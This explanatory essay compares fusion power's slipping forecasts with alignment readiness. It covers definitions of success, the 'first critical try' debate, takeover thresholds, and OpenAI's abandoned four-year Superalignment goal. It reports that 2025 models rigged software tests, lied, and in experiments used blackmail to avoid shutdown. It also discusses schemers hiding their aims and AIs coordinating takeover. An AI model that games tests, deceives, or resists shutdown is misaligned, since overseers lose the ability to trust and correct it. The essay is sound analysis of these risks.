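# Does AI alignment keep receding like fusion power?

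## What is a receding research goal, and what happened with fusion?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. A developer can run a short program that a model has written and fix whatever fails. Once models write more code than anyone reads, or do research that few people can follow, the developer has to rely on the models having the right aims. Alignment readiness means that alignment methods are good enough for the most capable system developers are about to build, and that people know they are.

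Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have been trying to make electricity from it since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, describes the technology as "forever mocked as '30 years away'". The expected date for being ready to align very capable AI might also keep moving back as the years pass, but testing that requires something more precise than the joke about fusion.

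### Remaining time

Suppose that in year t the forecasters in some field expect success in year F(t). The remaining time is the forecast date minus the date on which they make the forecast:

R(t) = F(t) − t

A research goal is receding if the estimated time remaining stays constant or grows as years pass, so that the forecast date moves at least one year later each year. For example, if researchers in 2000 expected success in 2020, the remaining time was 20 years. If in 2010 they still expected success in 2020, the remaining time had shrunk to 10 years and the work was on schedule. If they instead expected it in 2030, the remaining time was still 20 years, which is the pattern in the fusion joke. If they expected it in 2040, the remaining time had grown to 30 years.

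Many late projects are not receding. Let s be the number of years the expected completion date slips per calendar year. A project is on schedule when s = 0, and its remaining time stays constant when s = 1. If s stays constant below 1, a project that starts R years from completion takes R/(1 − s) years. A project expected to take 20 years therefore takes 40 if s is 0.5 and 200 if s is 0.9. If s stays at 1 or above, the project never finishes. Because s measures only how the forecast changes, researchers can make real progress while the date recedes, if each advance also shows them that the goal was further away than they had thought.

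### What fusion researchers could measure

Fusion researchers had a standard for measuring progress almost from the start, because in 1955 the physicist J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) go through the argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. It begins with the energy gain, Q, which is the energy that fusion reactions release divided by the energy that operators put in to heat and sustain the fuel. The least demanding fuel is a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron, which carries about four fifths of the energy out of the fuel, and a charged helium nucleus, which can stay behind and keep the fuel hot.

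Hot fuel also loses energy, partly by radiating it. The heating and the radiation both grow with the square of the density, so density cancels out when one sets them equal, and what remains is a minimum temperature: 4.3 keV in physicists' units, or about 50 million degrees. Colder fuel cannot keep itself hot, however well a machine holds it. Then there is heat that leaks away to the surroundings, and this is where time comes in. Write n for density, T for temperature and τ for the confinement time, roughly how long the fuel would hold its heat if nobody topped it up. Balancing all the heating against all the losses gives

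nTτ = 3T² / [(f + 1/Q) · ⟨σv⟩ · E/4 − C√T]

Here f is the share of the fusion energy that goes into charged particles, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei react at temperature T, E is the energy per reaction, and C sets the size of the radiation loss. The left side is the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. Once a designer picks a temperature and a target gain Q, physics determines the right side. Setting Q to infinity removes the 1/Q term and gives the requirement for ignition, in which the fuel heats itself with no outside help. This requirement on temperature and on density times confinement time is the Lawson criterion.

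*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) tabulates published results for the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel that holds the fuel with magnetic fields. The triple product (fuel density times temperature times confinement time) rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ keV seconds per cubic metre in the Soviet T-3 in 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in the US Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in 1995. That is an increase of about 40,000 times, or a doubling roughly every 20 months. No later tokamak in the table beats TFTR, and a 2023 shot on JET, the European machine in England, reached less than a fifth of TFTR's record.

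The plateau is partly due to the machines available. TFTR closed in 1997, and the US government never built a larger successor. JET's operators used their last campaigns to practise long pulses and prepare for ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected 7.4 × 10²¹ for ITER, about nine times the TFTR record.

The measure also has weaknesses, which its users know well. TFTR set its record because its fuel was exceptionally hot, and JET got a better energy gain in 1997 with a lower triple product. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, had fuel at only 2.6 keV, yet a simple chart puts it level with breakeven because it passed 10²¹. The breakeven line on that chart assumes about 20 keV.

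Theory fixes the conditions for reaching any given gain, but how much gain makes a plant worth building is a judgement, and that threshold has risen. Lawson took a gain of 2 as the mark of a useful reactor. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power probably needs a gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for laser ones, and they add that cost and public acceptance matter as much as gain.

### What happened to the dates

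The predicted dates for fusion power slipped. American, British and Soviet scientists began fusion research in secret in the 1950s. Dean recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion happens, proved much harder to contain than they had hoped. The three countries declassified the work in 1958. The tokamak revived the research in the late 1960s, the energy crisis brought funding, and in 1976 a committee chaired by Dean drew up a timetable.

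The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) made no single promise, so it is a little unfair that it is often cited as an example of fusion's broken promises. It set out five funding paths, called Logics, each with its own projection for a demonstration power plant. If the government met every reasonable request for money and staff at once, a plant could run around 1990. An accelerated programme would produce one in the early to mid-1990s, and the reference case, labelled "aggressive", would do so in 1998. With moderate growth in funding, the plant would come in the early 21st century. On the lowest path, research at an arbitrary level of support, "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The planners put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and noted that others would decide on the funding.

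Congress wrote the aim into law in 1980 as a 20-year, $20 billion effort. The energy crisis was ending, and the government never implemented the act. The country never built a major machine of the kind planned to follow TFTR. In 1990 a federal panel recommended 2025 as the new date for the demonstration plant, assuming that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but the 1996 budget was $244 million. The government's advisers then described a restructured programme with no target date.

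Dean attributes most of the delay to a lack of money. He thinks a tokamak from the 1990 plan would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if anyone had built it. He has a stake in that explanation, and nobody can test it. Still, the record supports a good part of it. The planners made their dates conditional on budgets that never came, so missing a date given as "1998, if funded" doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

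Laser fusion is harder to explain that way. It drew on the US defence budget and, by Dean's account, fared considerably better. In 2004 Dean expected the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser then under construction at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. On 5 December 2022, a NIF target first released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to it. Livermore scientists had earlier misjudged the physics by much more. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recalled that John Nuckolls, who conceived the laser approach there some sixty years ago, had predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but ignition took two million.

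Whether ITER is receding depends on the milestone. In 2024 its managers moved the start of operation from 2025 to 2034, which the headline of Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* describes fairly. The previous schedule dated from 2016, so the start slipped nine years in eight and was further away than before. ITER (2024) objects that the old 2025 milestone was a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value, whereas the 2034 start involves a more complete machine and leads straight into 27 months of research. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would use, moved only from 2035 to 2039, a slip of half a year per year, so that milestone is late but getting closer.

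| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast date | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 (reference case) | US demonstration plant | 1998 | 22 years |
| 1980 | US demonstration plant | about 2000 | 20 years |
| 1990 | US demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 years |
| 2004 | Ignition at NIF | about 2010 | 6 years |
| 2016 | ITER, start of operation | 2025 | 9 years |
| 2024 | ITER, start of operation | 2034 | 10 years |
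| 2016 | ITER, deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 19 years |
| 2024 | ITER, deuterium-tritium operation | 2039 | 15 years |

The American demonstration plant is the clearest case of a receding goal here. Between 1976 and 1990, its planned date moved back 27 years. One of ITER's two milestones also counts as receding, but the other does not, even though both are measured from the same pair of schedules. Anyone who wants to know whether alignment is receding will therefore have to choose a milestone first and keep using it.

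### Fusion in late 2026

Fusion is doing better than the joke suggests. NIF achieved a gain of 1.5 in 2022. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that an experiment on 7 April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. That is still far below a gain of 100, and it counts only the light delivered to the target, not the much larger amount of electricity needed to run the laser. Debris has since damaged the optics, and the operators have cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9 during repairs. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, Brunton (2026) expects an upgraded laser in 2032, if funding allows, with yields above 30 megajoules from 2.6 megajoules of light, a gain of about 12.

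ITER's builders have lately been ahead of schedule, though that schedule already included the 2024 delay. They installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, and the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). The machine's goal has not changed. It is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds, according to ITER's *Press conference*.

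A private company may get past a gain of 1 long before that. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with a new type of stronger magnet. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, wrote in August that it would start operating "in coming months". The company's engineers are aiming for a gain above 10, so SPARC could miss its target and still pass 1, and they have tested 13 of the main magnets with consistent results. Shankland works for the company, and SPARC's first runs will be at low power. But investors seem convinced. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company's latest funding round is the largest in fusion since its own in 2021, and Dina attributes the enthusiasm to the electricity that AI needs.

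### Four claims in one comparison

To say that alignment keeps receding like fusion is to make four claims at once, and they need not stand or fall together.

Alignment has no agreed measure of progress. Fusion researchers did have one, the triple product, which theory tied to a known threshold, but their dates slipped anyway. They could use it to tell how far they had to go, but not to predict when anyone would fund the next machine or what would go wrong inside it. So a good measure of alignment, if someone found one, would not by itself produce reliable dates, though it would be useful for showing when progress had stalled.

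Fusion also requires threshold success, which brings its main benefit only once the work passes a fixed level. A reactor with a gain of 0.9 sends no power to the grid, and neither does NIF with a gain of 4.13. If alignment is like this, methods that almost work on a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) would be little more useful than methods that don't work at all.

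The comparison also implies that insiders predict dates that are too early, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Fusion partly supports this. NIF was about twelve years late by Dean's estimate, despite decent funding, but the 1976 dates came with conditions that people later forgot. Alignment researchers' dates may also be too early, and should be read with any conditions attached to them.

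The remaining claim is that AI capability keeps advancing whether or not alignment methods are ready for the next system. Fusion has no counterpart to this. In 1979 the audit office of the US Congress warned legislators not to look to fusion for the country's near- or mid-term energy needs (GAO, 1979). The country met those needs from other sources, and when the energy crisis passed, the government let the fusion programme shrink. Decades of delay did real harm, but nobody was running a dangerous machine that needed fusion to make it safe. In alignment, the time left until the methods are ready matters mainly in relation to when developers build a system that needs them. Methods that arrive in ten years, exactly as forecast, would be comfortably early for a system thirty years away but too late for one three years away.

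## What would count as being ready, and is it all or nothing?

As with ITER's two milestones, a date for alignment means little until someone says what it is a date for. People in the field define success quite differently. Some of their targets could be met within a few years and others may never be, so a forecaster who switches between them can make the date appear to move earlier or later.

### Rival definitions of success

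*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the most careful definition, which starts with two goals. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. Failing on Safety counts as failing at alignment, but solving the problem requires achieving both goals, and also that someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely use their main abilities.

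This allows for outcomes that are neither failure nor a solution. People might never build superintelligent agents, which Carlsmith calls avoiding the problem. Or they might build them but dare to use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or in very restrictive settings, which he calls handling it. Either way, they might still get most of the benefits from, for instance, many fast AI systems that are only somewhat better than people.

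The definition is also weaker than it sounds. It doesn't require that anyone can safely build still more capable systems, that a careful developer can keep up with a reckless one, or that control lasts. A developer could solve the problem in this sense while someone else's rogue AI is about to win. Carlsmith accepts this because he mainly wants safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

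Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the field's best-known pessimist, sets a surprisingly low bar. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that far, and that reducing the risk below 5% would then take only slightly more effort. The AI researcher Stuart Russell sets a far higher bar. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky is describing an outcome he would be relieved to get, while Russell is describing what regulators should demand. A forecaster could easily expect the two standards to be met decades apart.

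Jan Leike's target could be reached much sooner. Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that his team needs only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence directly. He considers this much easier because the researchers would be supervising work in their own field, at a level they can still understand. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, he reasons, then so could a model that matches them. Whether AI can do this research is a question for later, but the choice of milestone affects the dates. Leike's could be reached on schedule while Carlsmith's keeps slipping, because building a trustworthy AI researcher would not by itself solve the problem of aligning superintelligence.

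Dangerous industries often use a narrower standard called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Of these standards, it is the closest to alignment readiness, because it also concerns one system and requires evidence. If an AI system is weak, its developer only needs to argue that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, so its motives hardly matter. The developer of a strong system has to argue that it wouldn't try, which depends on its alignment.

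All these definitions treat success as something people reach. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is an error, like expecting someone to publish the solution to geopolitical stability. Parents never "solve" raising children, and couples who stay happy keep renegotiating as they change. AI systems and the people they serve will change too, and those people already disagree with one another. A commenter objects that an automated system good at this managing and renegotiating would itself be a solution.

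The post is right that no single result will settle alignment for good. This rules out a date after which nobody needs to work on alignment any more, so anyone who means that by "ready" should forecast "never", and remaining time is then no use as a measure. It doesn't rule out judging a particular system ready at a particular time, just as a regulator can certify an aircraft even though airlines never finish making flying safe.

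### The first-try argument

The case for treating alignment as threshold success rests on a claim about testing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", and he and Nate Soares set out their reasoning in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the period until AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction "Before", and the period from then on "After". They argue that developers can test freely only Before, because nobody would survive a failed test After. But the methods have to work After, so however much developers test, they can't test the last step before taking it.

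Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. To find out whether a colleague, Bob, would abuse absolute power over a country, someone might first make him mock dictator of a town. They would learn little from his good behaviour, since the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Researchers could try to fix this by tricking a weak AI into believing it has a real chance to take over, and seeing what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this only tests AIs dumb enough to be fooled. Researchers might instead learn to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would do if it really could take over. But then they would need a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes far more intelligent, and they could only have tested that theory Before as well.

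A theory can also pass a huge number of tests and still fail outside the conditions of those tests. Newtonian mechanics made superb predictions for centuries, but engineers who relied on it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and strong theories, but think the field of AI lacks both.

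In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith argues that the phrase "first try" shouldn't worry anyone very much by itself. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, because a drinker who is poisoned doesn't get to learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody minds. People also get some very hard things right the first time. They landed on the moon by rehearsing in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The alarming premise is that developers can't do this with AI because they can't learn enough from safer tests, and that premise needs its own argument. One possible reason is that the systems might be working against the tests.

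Carlsmith also doubts that there has to be a moment when one AI could take over the world. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, perhaps no single system ever could, and he thinks this is worth working towards. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from being able to take over together, because people may come to depend on some advanced AIs to restrain others, for example in computer security. It would be harder still to stop many AIs from each seizing some power during the same war or disaster, because they could do so without coordinating, and cutting off communication between them wouldn't help. If there is a point at which takeover becomes possible, it could depend on all the AI systems in the world together, and people might not know when they had passed it.

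### Smooth progress and survivable failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", as Transformer quotes him. In his view, no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because building a model takes too much capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

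The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). His version of the dictator story has many generations of Bobs, who start as interns, then manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps one becomes mayor of a real town. Barak thinks a surprise takeover is very unlikely, because every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still doing everything else imperfectly. He expects failures to grow visibly larger, so if developers do fail, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". *Continuity assumptions*, another forum post, says that smooth progress should produce systems along the way that are somewhat superhuman but bad at planning a takeover, and systems that try to deceive but do it badly.

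Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, replies to this kind of argument in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. What people have learned from earlier spacecraft is all relevant, but they still get only one shot at deflecting it. Similarly, he argues, gradual progress in AI gives researchers useful practice on easier problems but not another attempt at the hard one. Harms adds that the book's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, so the lack of one so far doesn't refute it.

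A commenter under Barak's essay makes the disagreement fairly precise with a scenario involving two levels of capability. At level X, a scheming AI can reliably hide its aims, and at level Y, AI systems could take over. Either level could come first, even if progress is smooth. If X is far below Y, developers can only study schemers below X, which are bad at hiding and may differ from more capable schemers in other ways, yet the methods developed on them have to keep working all the way up to Y. If Y is close to X or below it, the early schemers will mostly give themselves away while people can still stop them.

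So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on there being a point at which AI could take over, and on behaviour before that point being a poor guide to behaviour after it. The change doesn't have to be abrupt. Garriga-Alonso's and Barak's arguments depend on dangerous tendencies showing up while failures are still survivable, in a form close enough to the lethal one for the lessons to carry over. They also depend on developers having the time and the will to fix the causes. Barak accepts that people might explain the failures away, and that AI systems throughout the economy could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once.

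The reply is weakest on timing. Another commenter under the essay agrees that progress will be fairly continuous, but expects it to be so fast that no AI will seize its developer's datacentre and get caught before another succeeds permanently. Several such incidents would reassure him, because people could learn from them. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* adds that someone might train a new model from scratch with a better learning algorithm, and then experience with earlier models might not transfer.

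The evidence so far doesn't show whether Barak or the pessimists are right. Leike lists models from 2025 that visibly misbehaved by rigging software tests, lying, or, in experiments, resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This fits Barak's picture, but the pessimists would also expect to see it early on, before any model was good at hiding its misbehavior.

### What partial alignment is worth

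Partial alignment is already commercially useful, unlike a fusion reactor below break-even. Barak points out that hundreds of millions of people wouldn't use AI systems if developers couldn't shape them into useful products. A coding assistant that rigs its tests is a bad product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix that fault. Fusion researchers depended for decades on governments to fund a distant result, whereas some alignment work already pays for itself, and demand for it should grow as AI takes on more valuable tasks.

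But the market rewards behaviour that customers can see and like. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. Developers had trained it on positive feedback from users, and many users still rated the flattering version highly, as the category-mistake post notes. A company could also train away each kind of misbehaviour it observes without removing the cause. A commenter who had worked with Barak on detecting scheming expects that in this case observed misbehaviour will fall to zero and "it will seem like progress". Good sales would then fit either view of what happens once AI could take over. They show that alignment, unlike fusion, has some benefits well short of a threshold, but protection against takeover could still be all or nothing.

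Even if it is, more alignment research can be worth doing at every stage, because nobody knows where the threshold lies. Write a for the quality of the methods and θ for the quality needed. The chance that the methods are good enough is

P(success) = P(θ ≤ a)

A forecaster who thinks the threshold θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 should count each extra point of a as adding one percentage point to the chance of safety, even though the methods will ultimately either work or fail. Fusion physicists can't value small steps in the same way, because they know roughly where their threshold is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, seems to think risk falls gradually with effort, since Transformer quotes him as writing that it is "very elastic to how much people try". *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) also treats alignment as a quantity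 of work, and gives a rough guess that 10–20% of it is done. But someone who is sure that θ is far out of reach, as Yudkowsky is, will see little value in the next few points.

### The moving target

Deuterium and tritium behave as they did when Lawson did his sums, but in alignment the requirement itself depends on what developers build. If c(t) is the capability of the system they are about to build in year t, they are ready when

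a(t) ≥ θ(c(t))

The threshold for being ready is nearly constant for fusion, but for alignment it rises as AI systems become more capable. Alignment methods can therefore improve every year while developers become less ready, because the threshold can rise faster than the methods improve.

One reason is that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. A weak model whose goals differ slightly from what people want will mostly do useful things. A much stronger model with the same difference might be able to satisfy its goals better by getting people out of the way.

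People also lose the ability to check what models are doing. Leike calls current work alignment "on easy mode" because researchers can still read what models produce, which they rely on to make training data and judge whether a fix has worked. With models whose actions they can't follow, he says, the work would be more like trying to raise a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the problems to be especially likely as AI becomes more powerful than people, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, then expands radically.

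Competition raises the requirement further. Carlsmith notes that safety methods have to be quick and cheap enough, given what rivals are doing, that nobody ends up causing a loss of control. A method that makes a system safe but takes three years to apply may be fine if the nearest rival is five years behind, but useless if the rival is three months behind.

Readiness also depends on how many times developers have to succeed. A commenter on Barak's essay thinks "first try" is the wrong phrase and describes a repeated game that people can lose only once. They align one superintelligence, and the next year they have to align a smarter one. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation brings an independent 5% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through ten generations is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of getting through all ten, developers would need to cut the risk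 to about 0.5% per generation. In practice, the risks may not be independent, and an aligned system might help align its successor, which would lower the later risks.

Carlsmith's target is fixed, because the least capable AI that counts as superintelligent is enough to meet it. But the target for alignment readiness changes with each new system, so developers could be ready for every model they release this year and still be far from ready for superintelligence.

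Alignment has one advantage over fusion, which is that AI developers can put off building systems that require better methods, while fusion engineers can't lower the temperature at which their fuel ignites. But Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the problem, because weaker ones would keep catching up unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.

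## What dates have alignment researchers given, and what became of them?

Alignment researchers rarely say when they expect to succeed. Many have a date in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, but few have one for aligning it. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the best-known date for alignment.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

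Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner had complained that hardly anyone was seriously trying to solve alignment. He counted about 300 technical alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. Only about seven were on the OpenAI team that studied how to align systems smarter than their supervisors. Very little of the research he looked at included a plan for solving the problem within five years.

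Aschenbrenner was still optimistic, because he thought such a small effort could fail even if the problem wasn't very hard. He compared the situation to February 2020, when a crash programme might have produced a COVID vaccine in six months but a few grants to scattered laboratories would not have. He gave no date. Like the American fusion planners of 1976, he thought the timing depended on how much effort people were willing to fund.

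OpenAI then promised a much larger effort, which Aschenbrenner joined. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over those four years. Leike wrote that this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

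The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, check that they could trust it, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike gave the schedule in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. By mid-2025, the team wanted to know which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. They wanted to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, which left a year, until mid-2027, for it to help with the rest.

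Leike attached conditions to this. If AI progress slowed down, he said, there might be no model good enough to do the research. His team had already tried GPT-4, which wasn't smart enough to be much use. With slower progress, the project would take longer, but "for the best reasons", because superintelligence would be further away too. If progress sped up, they might not have four years and would need a different plan. And if capable models arrived on time but the alignment work wasn't done, the team would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal.

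OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the team also convinced the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved it. This demanding test is close to the standard for alignment readiness.

The team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, cites six anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to the promised computing power and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

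One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how it would count the 20%. It could have been spread equally over four years, or OpenAI could have given 1–2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little and still been on course to keep its promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

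The team used ten of its 48 months and apparently only a small part of its computing budget, so it is hard to say whether four years would have been enough. It published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. OpenAI never set a later date.

The deadline is still a few months away, and few forecasters expect OpenAI to meet it. On the day of the announcement, NMorrison (2023), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, opened a question on whether OpenAI would announce success by 30 June 2027. In June 2026, the 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* together gave it a 1% chance. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, where in 2026 he still said his team needed a trustworthy AI to do alignment research. Under the 2023 schedule, OpenAI would have mostly finished building one by mid-2026.

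### Wentworth's yearly plans

The researcher John Wentworth has published a plan for alignment around the end of most years since 2021, so readers can see how his expectations changed. In the first, *The Plan* (2021), he argued that alignment researchers were too confused to make progress by trial and error. They didn't know which questions mattered or what they could safely ignore. He compared this approach to trying to reach the moon by improving the range of gliders.

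Wentworth wanted to start with abstraction, which is how a mind reduces a complicated world to a few useful concepts. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, for example, but predicting its behaviour mostly requires its temperature, its volume and the number of particles. If very different minds end up with the same concepts because of how the world is structured, people might be able to find those concepts inside an AI and check what it is thinking about. He hoped for a tool that could measure abstractions in any system as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature.

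He expected that in about five years the field would have a general roadmap and set of tools, or at least that he would have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not others adopted it. His median estimate for AGI was 10–15 years away, which would leave at least five years to use the tools. He gave the whole plan a better than even chance of working in time. He based the five-year estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling about how close the right ideas were.

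If time ran short, Wentworth would need to put together the best solution he could from whatever he understood by then. He thought this would probably take under a year, but he allowed 18–24 months to correct for the planning fallacy. He made no such correction to his five-year estimate.

The first delays were small. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. At the end of 2022 he reported that the theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and the practical work slightly slower. Attempts to find abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, had basically failed, although a test on a small image-generating network went well. He noted that theory advancing faster than practice can be a sign that the theory no longer matches reality, but the difference was too small to worry him yet.

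*The Plan − 2023 Version* still put abstraction first but changed the next step. In 2021 Wentworth had wanted to build an AI that learned human values, whereas now he wanted to search an AI's own concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI towards it. He called this a "median happy trajectory" and said he was working on obstacles that many different plans would run into. That is a sensible way to choose research when nobody knows which plan will work, but it makes it harder to put dates on progress, because the plan can change while the work continues.

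In 2024 Wentworth became much less hopeful. He and a collaborator had spent three or four months trying to turn the theory quickly into an image editor. It didn't work well, and they learned so little from the failure that they considered the project a major mistake. He had largely given up on the field finding a shared paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He was still pleased with the theory, which had gone far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person.

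He also estimated that the two of them needed to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. If being on track meant finishing in about ten years, which was one of his two estimates for AGI at the time, the work would take 30–40 years at their existing pace. In 2021 he had thought the plan would more likely than not work before AGI, which he expected in 10–15 years. By this rough calculation, the time the work still needed had at least doubled in three years. But he never gave the 30–40 year figure himself, and he thought a productivity gain of that size was quite plausible, since working with a partner had already made him about three times as productive.

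*The Plan − 2025 Update*, the latest in the series, describes their main result so far as a foothold, and perhaps the only rigorous one on the core problem. "We need to figure out the next foothold," he writes, and he calls that search "wide open, very exploratory". The five years he gave in 2021 run out this month. A year ago he was still looking for central parts of the theory, so he probably hadn't found his paradigm by then, even for his own use. A commenter on the update thinks his progress doesn't match how close he believes he is, and suspects he is trying to build a general theory from too few examples.

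### Which comes first?

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety and drew their expected dates for AGI on a whiteboard. Their combined estimate was close to the one on Metaculus. They then tried to do the same for solving alignment, but very few of them had ever thought about it. The few who answered arrived at 2037, then fifteen years away. Apart Research took this as a hopeful sign and tried to work out whether alignment would be solved before AGI arrived.

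Apart modeled the date for alignment as a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years. It drew random dates from this distribution and from Metaculus' forecast for a weak form of AGI, and alignment came first in about 59% of the draws.

A commenter objected that this treats the two dates as independent, which they almost certainly aren't. To see how much this matters, suppose for simplicity that both dates are normally distributed. Write μ_S and σ_S for the mean and standard deviation of the date for solving alignment, μ_A and σ_A for those of AGI, and ρ for the correlation between the two. The chance that alignment comes first is

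P(S < A) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_S) / √(σ_S² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Sσ_A)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If both standard deviations are 10 years, the dates are independent and the AGI date is centred on 2040, alignment has a 58% chance of coming first, close to Apart's result. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance rises to 75%. If the AGI date is centred on 2030 instead, the chance is 31% when the dates are independent and 6% when the correlation is 0.9. A strong correlation makes it more likely that whichever of the two is expected first comes first.

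There are good reasons to expect a link between the two dates. Leike's team needed capable models for its research, so slow AI progress would have delayed both. Apart accepted the objection and replied that it had only meant to show that such a calculation was possible.

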